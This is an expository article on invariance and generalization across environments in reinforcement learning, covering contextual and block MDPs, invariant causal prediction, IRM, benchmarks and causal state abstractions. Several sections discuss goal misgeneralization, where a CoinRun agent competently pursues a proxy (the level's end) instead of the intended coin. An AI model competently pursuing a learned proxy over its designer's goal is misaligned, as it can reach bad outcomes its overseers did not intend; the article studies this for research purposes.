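# Invariance across environments in reinforcement learning policies and state representations

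## What it means for an agent to be invariant across environments

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. The agent acts, a reward function scores the outcome, and a learning algorithm adjusts the agent so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more common. The agent can come to depend on anything that correlated with reward during training, including features unrelated to reward elsewhere. One family of remedies is to train the agent in several different environments and try to keep only what is invariant, meaning what holds in all of them.

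The game CoinRun is a simple example of the problem. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes a character that starts at the far left of a level, with a single coin at the far right and stationary and moving obstacles in between that kill the character on contact. The coin is the only source of reward. A program generates each level from a numerical seed, so the supply of different levels is practically unlimited. An agent that trains on enough of them becomes good at getting the coin, but it could have learned to seek the coin, the right-hand end of the level, or, as *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) suggests, the tall wall that stands there. In every training level, all of these targets lead the character to the same spot and earn the same reward. When Langosco and colleagues moved the coin, their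 agent generally ignored it and went on to the end of the level.

The coin is the intended goal here, the thing the designer's reward function rewards. The right-hand end is a cue, or proxy, which is a feature that occurs with the intended goal in training but is distinct from it.

### Decision problems and the agents that learn them

The standard model of such a game is the Markov decision process (MDP). It has a set of states $S$, a set of actions $A$, a transition function $T(s' \mid s, a)$ that gives the probability of each next state, a reward function $R$, and a distribution over starting states. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. Often the agent receives only an observation, such as a screen image, which may leave out part of the state. The model is then a partially observable MDP (POMDP).

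A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the rule by which the agent chooses actions. Training looks for a policy with a high return, the sum of rewards over an episode with later rewards discounted by a factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots = r_t + \gamma G_{t+1}$$

*Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a book-length overview of the field, illustrates discounting with $\gamma = 0.99$. A reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 if it arrives after 17, so discounting favours agents that reach the reward sooner. The value function $V_\pi(s)$ is the expected return from state $s$ when the agent follows $\pi$.

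Many reinforcement learning algorithms train two parts, an actor and a critic. The actor is the policy. The critic estimates the value function, and the algorithm uses these estimates to judge whether an action turned out better or worse than expected and adjusts the actor accordingly. The critic is distinct from the reward function, which the designer writes. It has to learn its estimates from experience and can pick up cues of its own. Langosco and colleagues found that their agent's actor and critic had learned different proxies, which makes it harder to say what the agent seeks.

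### Families of environments

An environment here is one decision problem from a family that shares some structure. Some papers call this a "domain". A level is one generated instance of a game or task, such as a single CoinRun layout.

The contextual MDP makes the idea of a family exact. Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, define it by adding to the MDP a set of contexts $C$ and a distribution $p(c)$ over them. The full state becomes a pair $(s, c)$, and the transition function has to satisfy

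$$T\big((s', c') \mid (s, c), a\big) = 0 \quad \text{whenever } c' \neq c$$

so that the context stays fixed for the length of an episode and changes only between episodes. The context plays the part of the seed. Rewards, dynamics, starting states and the appearance of the screen may all depend on it; only the set of actions has to stay the same. In CoinRun the context settles where the obstacles stand and where the coin lies, and ordinary training gives no probability to any context with the coin in the middle.

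Kirk and colleagues think this definition is almost certainly too permissive to support any guarantee about performance in new contexts, since it is easy to invent families in which the training contexts are unrelated to the others. Any method therefore needs a further assumption about what the environments share.

The block MDP is one such assumption, and much of the work on invariant representations relies on it. Du, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2019), in *Provably efficient RL with Rich Observations via Latent State Decoding*, start from a finite set of hidden states $S$, transitions $p(s' \mid s, a)$ between them, and an emission function $q(x \mid s)$ that produces an observation $x$ from the hidden state. Each observation can come from only one hidden state, so the observations fall into disjoint blocks $\mathcal{X}_s$, one per hidden state, and a perfect decoding function $f^*(x)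 = s$ exists. An agent with that decoder could plan over a small set of states instead of over observations. Zhang, Lyle and colleagues (2020), in *Invariant Causal Prediction for Block MDPs*, extend the definition to a family of environments that share hidden states, actions, transitions and rewards, but where each environment $e$ has its own emission function $q_e$. If two environments can produce the same observation, it must come from the same hidden state in both.

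A dishwashing robot, for example, could face two hidden states, *dirty* and *clean*. Washing dirty dishes earns a reward of 1 and makes them clean; every other action earns 0. The robot works in two kitchens, one with blue wallpaper and one with yellow, so the two states produce four images. The decoder maps both "dirty plates, blue wall" and "dirty plates, yellow wall" to *dirty*. Wallpaper is a nuisance feature because it doesn't affect current or future rewards. If the camera missed the sink, both states would produce the same image, so no decoder could recover the state and the problem would be a POMDP.

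Suppose the kitchen also has a lamp, and in the blue kitchen it is nearly always on when the dishes are dirty. Zhang and colleagues allow for such features in their relaxed block MDP, where irrelevant variables may correlate with the hidden state differently in each environment as long as they don't affect the expected reward. An agent that washes when the lamp is on earns almost as much reward in the blue kitchen as one that washes when the dishes are dirty, but it may earn very little in another kitchen.

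CoinRun with a moved coin fits this picture badly. The coin's position is part of the hidden state because it determines where the reward is. Moving the coin therefore puts the agent in states that training never included, rather than just changing how familiar states look. A method can succeed entirely at making the agent ignore backgrounds and still not help when the coin moves.

### Invariance in prediction

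The methods borrow their notion of invariance from statistics, where the task is to predict a target variable $Y$ from other variables. The underlying model is a structural causal model, which lists one assignment for each variable:

$$X_j \leftarrow f_j(\mathrm{Pa}(X_j), N_j)$$

Here $\mathrm{Pa}(X_j)$ stands for the direct causes of $X_j$, and $N_j$ is independent noise. An intervention replaces one or more of these assignments and leaves the rest unchanged. For example, it might hold a variable at zero or make it noisier. The full set of direct causes of $Y$ therefore predicts $Y$ in the same way under every intervention that leaves $Y$'s own assignment unchanged. Variables that are merely correlated with $Y$ may predict it differently under different interventions.

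Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, work through an example small enough to check by hand. $X_1$ is pure noise with variance $\sigma^2$. The target $Y$ equals $X_1$ plus further noise of variance $\sigma^2$. $X_2$ equals $Y$ plus noise of variance 1, so that $X_1$ is a cause of $Y$ and $X_2$ is an effect. One training environment has $\sigma^2 = 10$ and the other $\sigma^2 = 20$. Their formulas for the best linear prediction of $Y$ give these weights:

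| Variables used | Weights when $\sigma^2 = 10$ | Weights when $\sigma^2 = 20$ |
|---|---|---|
| $X_1$ only | 1 | 1 |
| $X_2$ only | 0.952 | 0.976 |
| $X_1$ and $X_2$ | 0.091 and 0.909 | 0.048 and 0.952 |

Only the regression on the cause, $X_1$, has the same weight in both environments. But the regression on both variables is more accurate in each environment, so ordinary training on the pooled data will produce something close to it, with nearly all the weight on the effect, $X_2$. An intervention that sets $X_2$ to a million makes that predictor very inaccurate but doesn't affect the one that uses $X_1$ alone.

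Invariant causal prediction (ICP), introduced in *Causal inference using invariant prediction* (Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen, 2015), uses this property to search for causes. It takes data on the same variables from several environments and tests whether each subset of the candidate predictors predicts $Y$ equally in all of them, with the same coefficients and the same distribution of errors. It keeps only the variables common to every subset that passes. If each test wrongly rejects a true hypothesis with probability at most $\alpha$, then with probability at least $1 - \alpha$ every variable kept is a cause of $Y$, provided that no environment interferes with $Y$ itself or with a hidden common cause. ICP can still miss causes. With a single environment, even the empty subset passes, so ICP identifies no causes; additional environments can only enlarge the set of causes that the data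 identify. The number of subsets to test also doubles with every added variable, and the variables must be plausible causes, which single pixels are not.

Invariant risk minimization (IRM) learns its own features instead of selecting from a list. Arjovsky and colleagues look for a representation $\Phi$, which turns raw input into features, and a predictor $w$ on top of it, such that the same $w$ is the best possible one in every training environment. With $R^e$ for the average error in environment $e$, the problem is

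$$\min_{\Phi,\, w} \sum_{e} R^e(w \circ \Phi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w \in \arg\min_{\bar{w}} R^e(\bar{w} \circ \Phi) \ \text{ for every training environment } e.$$

Suppose that 80% of the cows in one set of photographs stand on green pasture and 90% in another. The best weight to put on "green background" then differs between the two sets, so a representation that keeps the background violates the constraint, while one that keeps only the animal's shape can satisfy it. IRM's condition is weaker than ICP's because the amount of error may vary between environments as long as the best predictor stays the same. In the table's example, the noise in $Y$ changes, which would fail ICP's test on the errors. Because the exact problem is hard to solve, Arjovsky and colleagues instead add a penalty to the training error that grows when a small change to $w$ would reduce the error in some environment.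 They prove that invariance carries over from training environments to new ones when the relations are linear and the environments are varied enough, but they leave the nonlinear case open. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) describes a simple setting in which IRM selects an invariant predictor that generalizes worse than an alternative.

### What changes when predictions become actions

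A photograph of a cow stays the same whatever label a classifier gives it. An agent's action, on the other hand, alters what the agent sees next, and this spoils the neat separation between data and learner that ICP and IRM take for granted. The probability of a whole episode $\tau$ under a policy shows where the two mix:

$$p(\tau) = p_0(s_0) \prod_{t} \pi(a_t \mid s_t)\, p_S(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)\, p_R(r_t \mid s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$$

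The environment supplies the initial state, the transitions and the rewards, and the agent supplies $\pi$. If data from two environments look different, the mechanisms may differ, or the agent may have behaved differently in them. The policy also determines which data are never collected. A robot that washes only when the lamp is on collects no evidence about washing in the dark. The problem is worse in CoinRun. In the training levels of Langosco and colleagues, the coin lies next to the end wall and touching the coin ends the episode, so no behaviour would show the agent what the end of a level is worth without a coin.

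Return also depends on more than the next reward. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with CartPole, a standard task in which a cart has to keep a pole upright. The cart's position and the pole's angle are enough to predict the current reward, but predicting the return also requires their velocities, which determine where the cart and pole will be a moment later. A method that applied ICP to the reward alone and kept only its direct causes would discard the velocities and leave the agent unable to balance the pole. The agent needs the reward's direct causes and the causes of those causes, traced back through time.

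*Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (Ghosh, Rahme and Kumar, 2021) argues that training on a limited number of levels makes even a fully visible game partially observable in effect. The agent may see the entire screen, but its experience leaves open which of several possible decision problems it faces in a new level, and it has to take that uncertainty into account to behave well. The paper contends that supervised learning can often ignore such uncertainty without performing badly, but that reinforcement learning cannot.

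### What can be invariant, and how an agent can fail

The phrase "invariant agent" is ambiguous because it may refer to the agent's representation, its policy or a reward function. An invariant representation maps observations to features on which the same predictor or policy is best in every training environment. *Invariant Policy Optimization* (Sonar, Pacelli and Majumdar, 2020) gives the example of a robot that must fetch a key and open a door, with red and green keys in training and grey ones afterwards. A suitable representation encodes the presence of a key but not its colour. An invariant policy is a single rule for choosing actions that is optimal in all the training environments. An invariant reward function gives the same outcome the same reward in every environment. This property is worth requiring when the reward is learned, for instance from demonstrations, because a learned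 reward can also depend on a cue such as colour.

None of these guarantees the others. A representation of CoinRun might discard the scenery and keep the exact positions of the character, coin and wall, but a policy built on it could still head for the wall instead of the coin.

An agent can fail in a new environment by losing its capability, so that it runs into obstacles, gets stuck, or does nothing sensible. It can also remain capable but pursue something other than the intended goal, as the CoinRun agent did. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization. Both failures can produce equally low returns, so the score alone is not enough to distinguish them. Their formal definition compares two explanations of the agent's behaviour in the new environment. The first is that the agent is pursuing some reward function, averaged over many candidates, and the second is that the behaviour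 comes from an arbitrary policy with no particular goal. If the reward is low and the first explanation fits better on average, the failure counts as goal misgeneralization. The result depends on which reward functions are considered plausible beforehand, and one natural way of computing the fit is intractable in practice, so Langosco and colleagues checked the definition in a gridworld and relied on watching the agents' behaviour in the larger games.

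"Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning" argues that pursuing the wrong goal is potentially more dangerous than incompetence. An incompetent agent causes accidents, but an agent that competently pursues the wrong goal can use its skill to reach arbitrarily bad states.

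## How generalization to unseen environments is defined and measured

Researchers usually test an agent in new environments by training it on one set of contexts and measuring its expected return on another, which Kirk and colleagues call zero-shot policy transfer. Both sets come from the same contextual MDP, and the learning algorithm gets a fixed number of steps or episodes in the training set. "Zero-shot" means that the agent gets no training in the test contexts and no data from them beforehand, though it may still adapt within a single episode if it has a memory. In medicine, for instance, each patient could be a context, since patients respond differently to the same treatment, and the policy would have to treat a new patient well the first time.

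The most common summary number besides the test return itself is the generalization gap:

$$\mathrm{GenGap}(\pi) = R(\pi, C_{\text{train}}) - R(\pi, C_{\text{test}})$$

where $R$ is the expected return averaged over the contexts in a set. A small gap can mislead. A policy that acts at random does equally badly everywhere and has a gap of about zero. An agent that scores 9 in training and 6 in testing has a larger gap than one that scores 4 in both, but most users would want the first. Kirk and colleagues therefore recommend the test return as the main measure and the gap as a supplement, useful for breaking ties or where a user needs assurance that performance won't drop after training.

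Neither number measures how much better the agent could have done. In *Contextualize Me*, Benjamins, Eimer and colleagues (2022) measure this as the shortfall from the best possible return, averaged over contexts, which amounts to average regret. The best return is rarely known, so they approximate it by training a separate specialist agent on each context. In one experiment, they trained a general agent on CartPole with 64 different pole lengths, without telling it which length it faced. It scored at least 30 reward points below the specialists and finished about 40% fewer episodes. This shortfall occurred on the contexts the agent had trained on, so the generalization gap would not have revealed it.

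### How far the test contexts lie from training

In the mildest version of the protocol, training and test contexts come from the same distribution. An agent might train on 200 randomly chosen levels of a game and then face levels drawn from the whole supply. Harder versions need contexts with some structure, so that it makes sense to say that one lies between or beyond others. Kirk and colleagues give an example with two physical factors. During training, either friction varies between 0.5 and 1 while gravity stays at 1, or gravity varies between 0.5 and 1 while friction stays at 1. The possible tests then include:

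| Friction | Gravity | Kind of test |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1 | Interpolation: within the range and combinations of training |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | Combinatorial interpolation: each value occurred in training, but never together |
| 1.1 | 1.5 | Extrapolation: both values lie outside the training range |

During training, the agent never sees friction and gravity change together. Similarly, when a goal and a cue always coincide in training, the agent never sees them apart. In CoinRun, for example, moving the coin away from the end of the level creates a combination of positions that never occurs in training.

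The difficulty of generalizing also depends on the type of factor that varies. Kirk and colleagues expect interpolation to be easiest along a factor with a natural order, such as the number of objects, and generalization to be hardest for new values of an unordered factor, such as a game mode the agent has never seen. They see no reason why a standard policy should respond correctly to entirely unseen values, and think that doing so will require prior knowledge, stronger assumptions about what varies, or adaptation during the episode.

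How much performance drops outside the training range varies a great deal between tasks. *Inferring Behavior-Specific Context Improves Zero-Shot Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Ndir, Biedenkapp and Awad, 2024) uses a scale on which a random agent scores 0 and an agent trained only in the default context scores 1. On Pendulum, where the agent has to swing up a pendulum and hold it upright, the paper's method scored 1.01 for lengths inside the training range and −0.03 for lengths outside it. On Ant, a four-legged walking robot whose torso mass varied, it scored 1.04 inside the range and 1.06 outside. Performance on Ant did not drop outside the training range, but training on several masses also gained little over training on one.

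A test context can also be new in a weaker sense, if the agent could have reached the same situation during training but never did. *The Role of Diverse Replay for Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning* (Weltevrede, Spaan and Böhmer, 2023) calls a state reachable if some sequence of actions in the training contexts leads to it with non-zero probability. A policy that is optimal from every reachable state must also be optimal in any test that starts from a reachable state. Ordinary training does not guarantee such a policy, because it only requires good behaviour along the routes the agent normally takes.

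Weltevrede and colleagues tested the idea in a small grid world of four rooms, training agents on 40 starting states. One test set changed the agent's position and direction but kept the goal and doorways of a training level, so agents could reach every start during training. The other also changed the doorways, which made every start unreachable. Agents that kept exploring for longer, with enough memory to keep all their experience, did better on both test sets, while their training returns hardly changed. The proof covers only the reachable set, and they attribute the improvement on the unreachable set to better learned representations. The proof also doesn't cover a CoinRun level with a moved coin, which is unreachable because no action in a normal level moves the coin.

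### What the main benchmarks vary

Procgen is the standard benchmark for generalization across levels. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) introduced it as a suite of 16 games, including CoinRun. In each game, a program generates the layout, the graphics, and where and when objects appear. The rules, the 15 available actions and the format of the screen image stay fixed. The recommended test is to train on 500 levels at the hard setting, or 200 at the easy one, and evaluate on the full distribution of levels.

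Cobbe and colleagues varied the number of training levels from 100 to 100,000 and found that agents strongly overfitted to small sets in almost all the games. Closing the gap between training and test scores took as many as 10,000 levels. In many games the training score also rose once the set was large enough, which is unusual in machine learning because larger training sets are normally harder to fit. They attribute this rise to the mix of levels acting as an unplanned curriculum. In some games the gap at 500 levels was small only because the agent did poorly in both training and testing.

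In another version of the experiment, the agent always met the same levels in the same order, roughly as in the older Atari benchmark. In most games, agents became competent at the first several levels, but tests with the levels in random order showed that they had learned almost nothing about the game in general.

Other benchmarks keep the task and change how it looks. Several build on the DeepMind Control Suite, in which an agent has to move or balance simulated bodies. *The Distracting Control Suite* (2021) adds visual distractions at several levels of difficulty. Kirk and colleagues report that these distractions range from changes in object colours to changes in camera angle, and that no method could solve the hardest combinations at the time of their survey. They class the DMControl Generalization Benchmark as varying only the observations. Such tests keep the body, its physics and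 the reward the same, so they fit the block MDP described earlier fairly well.

CARL, a library from Benjamins and colleagues, lets researchers set physical quantities such as gravity, friction, mass or limb length in familiar tasks. Of its 145 adjustable features, 99% influence the dynamics and only 4% the reward, so changing them may make the agent's body heavier or the floor more slippery but seldom changes what counts as success.

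Environments used to test generalization commonly vary states and observations more than rewards. Of the 55 environments in the survey by Kirk and colleagues, 76% vary the agent's states, 53% vary the observations, and 36% vary the reward, but none varies the reward alone. Changing graphics or rearranging objects is easier than designing a family of goals, especially since a single policy often can't succeed at every goal unless the agent is told which one applies.

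### The argument over procedural generation

In a purely procedural benchmark, the researcher chooses only a seed, and the program generates the level from it. Levels from neighbouring seeds may differ in layout, colour and number of enemies at once. The researcher can choose how many seeds to train on, but cannot train on narrow corridors and test on wide ones without labelling the levels by hand or modifying the generator. Kirk and colleagues conclude that such benchmarks measure a general kind of robustness and are a poor basis for research on any particular kind. If a method raises the score, researchers cannot easily tell which kind of variation the policy has learned to handle.

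Benjamins and colleagues make the same complaint, and their experiment with CARL shows that varying an environment in a controlled way can reveal differences that a single average over random seeds would hide. They trained an agent on standard Pendulum and then changed one quantity at a time, from 0.1 to 2.2 times its normal value. Changing the range of starting angles or starting speeds made little difference, but changing gravity, the pendulum's length, its maximum speed or the simulation's time step hurt performance badly.

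The best case for procedural generation is Cobbe and colleagues' earlier fixed-sequence experiment, which shows how easily an agent can memorize a handful of levels. This is good evidence that a benchmark needs many levels, but it doesn't address the objection that researchers can't tell how those levels differ. Kirk and colleagues agree that variety is needed and say that procedural generation is often the only good way to get it. They favour combining it with manual specification, as in MiniHack, where researchers can specify as much of a level as an experiment requires and have a program generate the rest.

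### Whether it helps to show the agent its context

Researchers who control the context can also tell the agent what it is, and in principle the agent sometimes needs to know. Suppose an action taken in the same visible state earns a reward of 10 in one context but only 1 in another, where a different action earns 10. A policy that sees only the state cannot choose the best action in both contexts. Benjamins and colleagues prove more generally that a policy that is optimal in every context is guaranteed to exist only if it can depend on the context. A single invariant policy can therefore be optimal in every context only if the best actions never conflict or the observation reveals the context.

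Benjamins and colleagues appended the context to the observation, with mixed results. The added context made learning faster and more stable and improved final performance for a simulated walker in fluids of varying viscosity. It made no meaningful difference to mean performance on Pendulum with varying lengths. On CartPole, it helped with some combinations of factors, but when gravity and pole length varied together, the agent without the context did much better, perhaps because the two effects cancel out. Neither agent handled unseen combinations reliably.

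Ndir and colleagues used CARL to compare how agents perform when the context is hidden, visible or inferred by the agent. In their method, a small network compresses recent transitions (a state, an action and the next state) into a short code, which the policy receives along with the current state. They train this network together with the policy so that the code retains the information useful for acting well. The figures below are returns summed over all of training, and higher is better.

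| Task (what varies) | Hidden context | Visible context | Inferred context |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole (time step) | 287,170 | 283,847 | 285,528 |
| Pendulum (length) | −115,649 | −80,745 | −78,892 |
| MountainCar (engine power) | 1,722 | 1,104,599 | 510,677 |
| Ant (torso mass) | 57,552 | −20,673 | 62,282 |

Ndir and colleagues intended the agent that sees the context to serve as an upper bound, since it has the true value. It behaved like one on MountainCar, but on Ant it did far worse than an agent with no information about the context. This suggests that how an agent receives the context matters as much as whether it does. Inferring the context isn't reliably better either. On MountainCar, an older approach that trains the inference network separately, to predict the next state, generalized better than their method to new values of the engine's power.

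### Language-model agents in unfamiliar environments

Developers now also use reinforcement learning to train language models as agents that act over many steps, often in environments far narrower than those in which people use the models. In *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in one text environment at a time and tested it in the others. The environments were WebShop (a simulated online shop), Sokoban (a puzzle about pushing a box to a target), ALFWorld (household tasks) and SciWorld (tasks in a simulated laboratory). They differ in their goals and available actions as well as their appearance, so moving between them is a much larger jump than moving between CoinRun levels.

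Training raised success in the training environment and usually lowered it elsewhere. Agents trained in SciWorld or Sokoban kept the most of their ability in other environments, and those trained in ALFWorld kept the least. Liu and colleagues link this to the amount of information in each state and the difficulty of planning. They measure information by the length of the state in characters, which is about 3,100 for Sokoban and 1,600 for ALFWorld. They measure planning difficulty by the number of steps an agent takes, counting a failed attempt as 50 steps, the maximum. Realism did not predict transfer, since Sokoban, an abstract box puzzle, preserved more ability than ALFWorld, a realistic household. Less learning in Sokoban does not fully explain the result either. When Liu and colleagues doubled the training time, the gain in Sokoban rose to about 68 percentage points, but the agents still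 generalized better overall than those trained in ALFWorld or WebShop. The pattern is tentative because it rests on only four environments, and Liu and colleagues call their evidence indicative rather than conclusive.

They then intervened on the first property. In about half of the training episodes they inserted text with no bearing on the goal, such as a remark that the wall is blue or a description of a monitor showing a shopping page. The task, the actions and the rewards stayed as they were. They did this for two starting models, one of which had first learned from example episodes in ALFWorld, WebShop and SciWorld. Averaging their success rates over the environments outside training gives the following percentages:

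| Starting model | Trained in | Before this training | After ordinary training | After training with irrelevant text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without examples | ALFWorld | 23.5 | 14.6 | 17.5 |
| Without examples | WebShop | 19.2 | 11.8 | 14.4 |
| Without examples | Sokoban | 30.1 | 17.8 | 23.0 |
| With examples | ALFWorld | 23.5 | 16.8 | 17.9 |
| With examples | WebShop | 18.0 | 13.3 | 17.7 |
| With examples | Sokoban | 26.1 | 22.3 | 23.6 |

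The added text reduced the damage from narrow training in all six cases, but the average always stayed below its level before training. For the model without examples, Liu and colleagues report relative improvements of 33% to 43%, but their own success rates imply 20% to 30%. They take the experiment as causal evidence that richer states improve transfer, but the agents could equally have benefited from practice at ignoring nuisance features.

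The examples protected performance in the environments they covered but made performance in Sokoban, which they left out, more vulnerable to later training. Letting the model reason step by step before acting usually improved transfer, sometimes by a large margin. The model that had seen examples reached a 30.5% success rate in WebShop after training in ALFWorld with this reasoning, but only 1% after training without it.

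### Why a high score does not identify the goal

CoinRun places the coin at the right-hand end in both its training levels and its standard test levels. An agent that seeks the coin therefore has the same test return and generalization gap as an equally skilled agent that seeks the end. Training on 10,000 levels instead of 500 does not distinguish them, because the extra levels come from the same generator. *Measuring Sample Efficiency and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks* (2021), on a competition that used Procgen, explains that the games generally place objects at random among valid locations, sometimes under game-specific constraints. Such a constraint keeps the coin at the right-hand end in every standard CoinRun test level.

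Visual benchmarks can reveal that an agent depends on background colour, but they do not change the underlying task, so a cue in the task itself, such as a position that always coincides with reward, remains during testing. CARL mostly changes the physics and rarely the reward. Liu and colleagues measure success rates in environments with different goals, but their model is given a description of its task, and a low success rate could mean either that it has lost a skill or that it is pursuing a different goal.

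Telling the two CoinRun agents apart requires a level where pursuing the cue gives a worse result than pursuing the intended goal. Langosco and colleagues used such levels, in which the coin had been moved.

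## Finding the state variables that cause reward

One way to stop an agent from relying on a cue is to remove it from the agent's input. Zhang and colleagues try to do this by working out which variables in the observation affect reward, now or later, and training the agent on those alone. They propose one algorithm for observations that are already a list of variables, such as positions and speeds, and another for images.

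Both algorithms look for a model-irrelevance state abstraction, or MISA. It groups observations so that, for every action, all the observations in a group have the same expected reward and the same probability of leading to each group at the next step. This is a form of bisimulation, and it keeps everything an agent needs to plan well. In the dishwashing example, it would group dirty plates in the blue kitchen with dirty plates in the yellow kitchen.

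### What the environments must have in common

Zhang and colleagues assume the block structure described earlier, in which every observation comes from exactly one hidden state. They also assume that variables influence each other only from one time step to the next. The state and action at time $t$ can affect the reward at $t$ and the state at $t+1$, but two variables at $t+1$ must be independent given the observation at $t$. Suppose dishes get dirty at random and a lamp comes on when they do. The assumption holds if the lamp comes on one step later, but not if it comes on at the same moment.

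The remaining assumption is that each environment comes from intervening on a single variable in the observation. For example, one kitchen might have a lamp that is always on, and another a lamp that flickers. According to an appendix, this variable must not be one of the causes of reward. If dishes got dirty faster in one kitchen, its hidden states would have different transition probabilities, and the two kitchens would no longer belong to the same block MDP.

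This condition excludes changes to gravity or pole length in CARL, which alter how the relevant variables evolve. It also excludes moving the coin in CoinRun. The theory applies to environments that differ only in ways that don't affect reward.

### Why the agent needs the reward's ancestors

We start with the variables that directly determine the reward, $S_R$. We then add the variables that cause those one step earlier, then the causes of these, until there are no new variables to add. The resulting set is the reward's ancestors, $\mathrm{AN}(R)$. Zhang and colleagues state in Theorem 1 that keeping exactly these variables gives a model-irrelevance abstraction in every environment of the family, including those the agent never trained in.

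The proof compares two observations that agree on all the ancestors. They give the same reward because the ancestors include $S_R$. They also give the same probabilities for the ancestors' next values, because every cause of an ancestor is itself an ancestor. Both facts hold in every environment because the environments differ only in variables that are not ancestors.

In the earlier CartPole example, suppose that two states have the cart in the same place and the pole leaning 5 degrees to the right. The pole is rotating to the right at 50 degrees per second in one state and to the left at the same speed in the other. A tenth of a second later, the pole leans about 10 degrees to the right in the first case and is upright in the second. An abstraction that kept only position and angle would group the two original states together, even though their next states belong to different groups and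 they may require different pushes. Under the theorem, the abstraction keeps the velocities because they are ancestors of later rewards.

### Tracing causes back from the reward

The theorem assumes a known causal graph, but an agent doesn't have one. Zhang and colleagues' linear algorithm looks for the reward's ancestors by applying ICP repeatedly. It labels each stored transition with its environment, then runs ICP with the reward as the target. In CartPole, this should return position and angle. The algorithm then takes each of these as a new target and looks for the variables that predict its next value, which should add the velocities. It stops when no run produces a new variable.

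The published pseudocode adds newly found variables to the set of variables to keep and then skips any variable already in that set, so a literal implementation would stop after finding the reward's direct causes. The accompanying text makes clear that the search should continue past them. Keeping a separate record of which variables have already served as targets fixes the problem.

Every run of ICP carries some risk of including a variable that is not a cause, and these risks add up. Zhang and colleagues therefore divide the significance level $\alpha$ by the number of variables $n$. With four variables and an overall level of 5%, each run uses 1.25%. At this stricter level, ICP rejects fewer subsets and so becomes more likely to miss a true cause.

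ICP must now repeat its search for every target, and the number of subsets it may have to test grows exponentially with the number of variables. With twenty variables, there are 1,048,576 subsets per target. Peters and colleagues suggest assuming a maximum number of causes, which reduces the count to 1,351 if the maximum is three. They also suggest discarding unlikely predictors first with an ordinary regression method, though this weakens the guarantee from $1-\alpha$ to $1-2\alpha$. A fast method for the general case is unlikely, because *Fundamental Computational Limits in Pursuing Invariant Causal Prediction and Invariance-Guided Regularization* (2025) shows that the problem is NP-hard. A polynomial-time algorithm for it would prove that P = NP, which most computer scientists believe is false.

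Zhang and colleagues tried the linear algorithm on a system with three variables:

$$x_1' = x_1 + \varepsilon_1, \qquad x_2' = x_2 + \varepsilon_2, \qquad x_3' = x_2 + \varepsilon_3$$

Here a prime marks the value at the next step and each $\varepsilon$ is noise. Nothing depends on $x_3$, so it has no use as a predictor. The algorithm used data from three environments with different noise and kept $x_1$ and $x_2$. Zhang and colleagues then fitted one linear model to these two variables and another to all three, and tested both in new environments that set $x_3$ to fixed values.

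A regression on limited data rarely gives a useless variable a weight of exactly zero. Suppose the larger model predicts $x_2' = x_2 + 0.1\,x_3$. The extra term hardly matters while $x_3$ stays near zero, but setting $x_3$ to 100 produces an error of $0.1 \times 100 = 10$, and setting it to 1,000 produces one of 100. The model without $x_3$ is unaffected. This matches the experiment, where the smaller model had no generalization error and the larger model's errors grew with the intervention. The example is deliberately easy, since the relations are linear and there were only three candidates for ICP to test.

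### Which environments make the causes identifiable

Lyle (2022) claims in *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* that as few as two or three training environments can be enough to identify the right causal structure, and contrasts this with the thousands of levels that standard training needs. The reduction comes from assuming that the environments share structure, and it depends on what differs between them.

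Peters and colleagues prove that ICP finds every direct cause in a linear model with Gaussian noise if, for each variable other than the target, some environment intervenes on that variable alone. A single additional environment can also be enough if it disturbs the noise of all those variables at once. Zhang and colleagues require these conditions for each ancestor of the reward.

This requirement conflicts with their rule that environments may differ only outside the ancestors. Suppose the kitchens differ only in their lamps and the robot acts at random in all of them. Dishes are then dirty equally often in every kitchen, and the rewards have the same distribution. ICP therefore returns no causes of reward, as it does with a single environment. In the three-variable experiment, the environments changed the noise of every variable, including the two that the algorithm was supposed to keep.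 Intervening on a single irrelevant variable does not provide the variation that ICP needs, but starting episodes with different proportions of dirty dishes in each kitchen might, without changing the transitions.

If the training environments vary too little, a representation can also include an irrelevant variable. Zhang and colleagues give the case of a variable that has the same value in every training environment, such as a lamp that is always on. A representation that includes the lamp meets the definition of a model-irrelevance abstraction throughout training, but can fail to meet it in a new kitchen where the lamp flickers.

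The method also needs to know which environment each transition came from. Errors in these labels do limited harm to ICP. Peters and colleagues show that merging two environments preserves the guarantee against false causes but may make fewer true causes identifiable. They also allow dividing a single dataset into artificial environments, as long as the dividing variable is not an effect of the target. For example, dividing a robot's data by time of day could be valid, but dividing it by whether the episode succeeded would not be, because success depends on the reward. They do not establish how many causes such a division can reveal.

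### Learning the representation from images

Testing subsets of pixels is hopeless, so for images Zhang and colleagues train a set of neural networks together:

- A shared encoder $\phi$ turns the image into a code $z$, which should contain what matters for reward in all environments.
- A separate encoder $\psi^e$ for each environment produces a second code for everything else, such as the wallpaper.
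- A shared dynamics model predicts the next $z$ from the current one and the action, and environment-specific models do the same for the second code.
- A decoder combines the two predicted codes into a prediction of the next image.
- A shared reward model predicts the reward from the action and the values of $z$ before and after it.
- A classifier $C$ tries to identify the environment from $z$ alone.

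The training objective for the shared parts is to minimize

$$J_{\text{ALL}} = J_D + \alpha_R J_R - \alpha_C H(C(\phi))$$

$J_D$ is the squared error in predicting the next image and $J_R$ the squared error in predicting the reward. $H$ is the entropy of the classifier's output, which is highest when the classifier assigns every environment the same probability. The weights $\alpha_R$ and $\alpha_C$ set the importance of the last two terms.

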